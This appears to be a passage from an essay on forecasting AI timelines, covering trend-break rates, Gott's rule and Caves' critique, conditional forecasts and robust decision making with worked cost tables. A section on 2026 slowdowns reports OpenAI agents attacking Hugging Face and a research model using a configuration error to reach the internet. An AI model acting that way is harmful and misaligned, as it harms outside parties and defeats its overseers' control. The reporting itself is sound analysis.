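Even the upper bound depends on whether one counts by years or by data points. The rate of large robust jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, but 1.4% per new data point. If AI sets a new record six times a year, the second figure implies about an 8% chance of such a jump each year, 80 times the first. Counting by years probably understates the risk for a field that moves as fast as AI, because many of the older trends went centuries with hardly any progress, but counting by records may overstate it, because each record is less likely to be a large jump when records are small and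 frequent.

Grace's account of the intercontinental missile is more useful than any of the averages, because it shows that forecasters could have predicted one of the jumps. An unpowered missile has to start at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to make the crossing was bound to break the speed record for delivering a weapon by a wide margin. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and anyone following both could have expected the jump when rockets reached that range. Forecasters in other fields can look for a rival method that is improving quickly but can't yet compete because it falls short on some other requirement.

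### Inferring a trend's future from its age

When forecasters have no good count of breaks, some use the trend's age instead, as Alexander did with Lindy's law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known argument for this in 1993. If nothing is special about the moment someone observes a process, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the process's life. It has an even chance of falling in the first half, in which case the process will last at least as long again as it already has. The same reasoning leads to the formula Alexander used, also called Gott's rule.

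The formula gives different results for the seven-year-old trend in AI and the faster trend that began about two years ago.

| Assumption | Trend lasts 16 more months | Trend lasts 28 more months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a break each year | 74% | 59% |
| Trend is seven years old | 84% | 75% |
| Trend is two years old | 60% | 46% |

It makes sense to give each growth rate the age of its own trend. With equal weights, this lowers the chance of arrival at 16 months from 37% to 30% and leaves the chance of arrival by 28 months at about two thirds.

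Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning doesn't support predictions like these. About half of all ongoing processes are in the first half of their lives, but once someone knows the age of a particular process, the prediction depends on how long such processes usually last, which Gott's argument doesn't include. His formula is right only if the process has no identifiable time scale, such as a normal lifespan.

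In 1999 Caves tested Gott's rule on the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. The rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott \$1,000 that it would die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, partly on the grounds that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves confirmed that none had reached twice its age.

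In his original critique of Gott's rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves shows that the rule amounts to a break rate of one divided by the trend's present age. That rate is 14% a year for a seven-year-old trend and falls as the trend gets older. A constant break rate ignores age, and other assumptions lie between the two. Caves also points out that successful predictions are weak evidence for the rule because its ranges are so wide. For the musical *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, the 95% range for its remaining run was 100 days to 415 years.

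People also state Lindy's law in two versions that are easy to confuse, one about the mean remaining lifetime and one about the median. According to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), if the mean remaining lifetime is proportional to present age, lifetimes must follow a power law steep enough to have a finite mean. Alexander wrote that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but his 22% chance of the AI trend ending within two years comes from treating seven years as the median remaining lifetime. If seven years were the mean, the chance would be 40% and the median would be 2.9 years.

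AI does have some known time scales, such as how long reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets can keep growing and how long power stations take to build. Researchers also affect how long a trend lasts. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects faster progress than Lindy's law implies because the number of AI researchers is growing so quickly, and he treats the law as an upper bound. A trend's age is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about it, but information about what drives the trend should quickly replace it.

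### Forecasts that depend on what people decide

A forecaster can also leave some kinds of break out of the forecast and say so. For example, the AI Futures Project now gives dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its supporting documents previously implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been leaving them out. The project decided that a conditional date was more informative than an attempt to guess how likely each degree of slowdown is.

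The project's dates are therefore projections, and anyone who needs a prediction still has to estimate the chance that the condition holds:

$$P(\text{arrival}) = P(\text{full speed})\,P(\text{arrival}\mid\text{full speed}) + P(\text{slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival}\mid\text{slowdown}).$$

Suppose the chance of arrival within 28 months is 67% at full speed and 20% if governments or companies slow development down. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance of arrival is about 53%. A reader who overlooks the full-speed condition will think it is 67%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also harder to compare over time now that the project states this condition explicitly. It had not yet done so in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), when Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

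In 2026 AI companies showed that they could choose to slow down. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI announced its response in August. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research. Also in August, Anthropic wrote that it had paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

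OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

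OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress everywhere, they would have delayed a capability 16 months away by less than a month. So they barely affect the forecast dates, but they show that OpenAI can choose to slow down. OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping development of systems that it can't make safe enough.

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models did something alarming. If more capable models cause worse incidents, slowdowns will become more likely as the trend continues. In that case, a forecaster can't use the same chance of a slowdown for every year, and fast early progress might even make it more likely that the technology arrives late.

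### Choosing a plan that can survive a wrong forecast

Some researchers think planners should spend less effort on improving the forecast and more on finding plans that don't depend on it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, developed this approach at RAND, now called *robust decision making*. (This is Steven Popper, a policy analyst, not the philosopher.) The approach is meant for *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are.

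In a 2015 talk at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Lempert set out the book's main principles. Planners should consider many plausible futures, look for strategies that are robust instead of optimal, and change those strategies as they learn more. As Lempert and Popper describe it, planners propose a strategy that might do well across a wide range of futures, and a computer tests it, for instance by searching for futures in which it fails. The planners then revise the strategy and repeat the process.

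Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to build a programme for testing dangerous AI systems. The costs below are invented and include the damage from being unprepared.

| Plan | Capability arrives in 16 months | Trend breaks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full programme now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start small and expand on a warning sign | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 40 | 0 | 30 |

A plan's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. Starting small is never the cheapest plan, but it is the robust choice because its regret is at most 3.

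Starting small works only if the regulator can recognise the warning sign in time. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend building adjustments into a policy from the start. Their example for climate change is a "safety valve" that keeps emissions falling without letting the cost get too high. For AI, the regulator could decide in advance to expand the programme if time horizons pass a certain length by a certain date, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

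The warning also has to come early enough. If expanding the programme takes six months, the regulator must decide by month ten. If the four-month and seven-month trends start from the same horizon, the faster trend's horizon takes a little over nine months to become twice as long as the slower one's. That twofold gap is no bigger than the usual error in METR's estimate for a single model, so one new result before month ten would barely help show which rate is right. Several results would help more, and if together they are three times as likely under the faster rate, a forecaster who began with equal weights should move to 75% for the faster rate and 25% for the slower. The regulator could also watch things that change before the horizon does, such as spending on training.

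A planner can still choose the wrong warning signs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts a future in which AI spreads like earlier technologies with one in which familiar trends and governance tools quickly become obsolete. In the second case, a warning sign based on the old trend might come too late or never appear.

### Do vivid scenarios get too much influence?

Robust planning can let a frightening but very unlikely scenario decide the policy if planners test strategies against each plausible future without giving any of them a probability. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which a disaster next year would cost 200 unless the full programme is already running. The largest regret from starting small rises from 3 to 190, and the full programme becomes the robust choice, whether the disaster has a 10% chance or one in a million.

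Defenders can reply that the scenario should start a discussion about probability instead of ending it. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes testing strategies over many possible paths to identify the scenarios that matter for policy. The planners can then ask how likely such a scenario would have to be to change their choice. If the capability otherwise has a 40% chance of arriving in 16 months, starting small costs 7 on average, 3 less than the full programme. A disaster with a probability of about 1.6% would cancel that saving. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well below or well above 1.6%.

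This is a good reply, but it reintroduces rough probabilities. It also doesn't settle which scenarios to test, and people probably find it easier to propose vivid ones than dull ones, such as a slow decline in funding.

### The case against putting numbers on deep uncertainty

Many researchers who work on deep uncertainty distrust probabilities, with good reason. A 50% weight on one growth rate looks as exact as a 50% chance of heads, even though the weight is a guess and the chance of heads is based on a great many coin tosses. Once the weight is in a report, readers may forget it was a guess and choose a plan that works well only if the figure is right. Lempert warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. Deutsch would reject the number altogether because it doesn't come from an explanation.

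The usual answer is that every decision implies a probability anyway. If $q$ is the chance that the capability arrives in 16 months, and the trend otherwise breaks, the regulator's plans have these average costs:

- The full programme costs 10.
- Starting small costs $3 + 10q$.
- Waiting costs $40q$.

Waiting is cheapest only if $q$ is below 10%, and building the full programme now is cheapest only if $q$ is above 70%. A regulator who refuses to estimate $q$ and waits is still acting as if $q$ were below 10%, without stating that judgement.

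This answer is correct but limited, because the implied probability depends on the costs, which may be just as uncertain. If being unprepared costs 400 instead of 40, waiting is the cheapest plan only when $q$ is below about 0.8%. The regulator might also be waiting because it has no budget, in which case its choice isn't evidence of what it believes.

In the example, starting small is the cheapest plan for any $q$ between 10% and 70%, so a forecaster who says 20% and one who says 60% should both recommend it. They need to settle their disagreement only if the costs change or new evidence moves one of them outside that range. Giving a range of probabilities is therefore often enough, and it is more honest than choosing a single figure. Planners should still write the range down so that others can check later whether it was reasonable.
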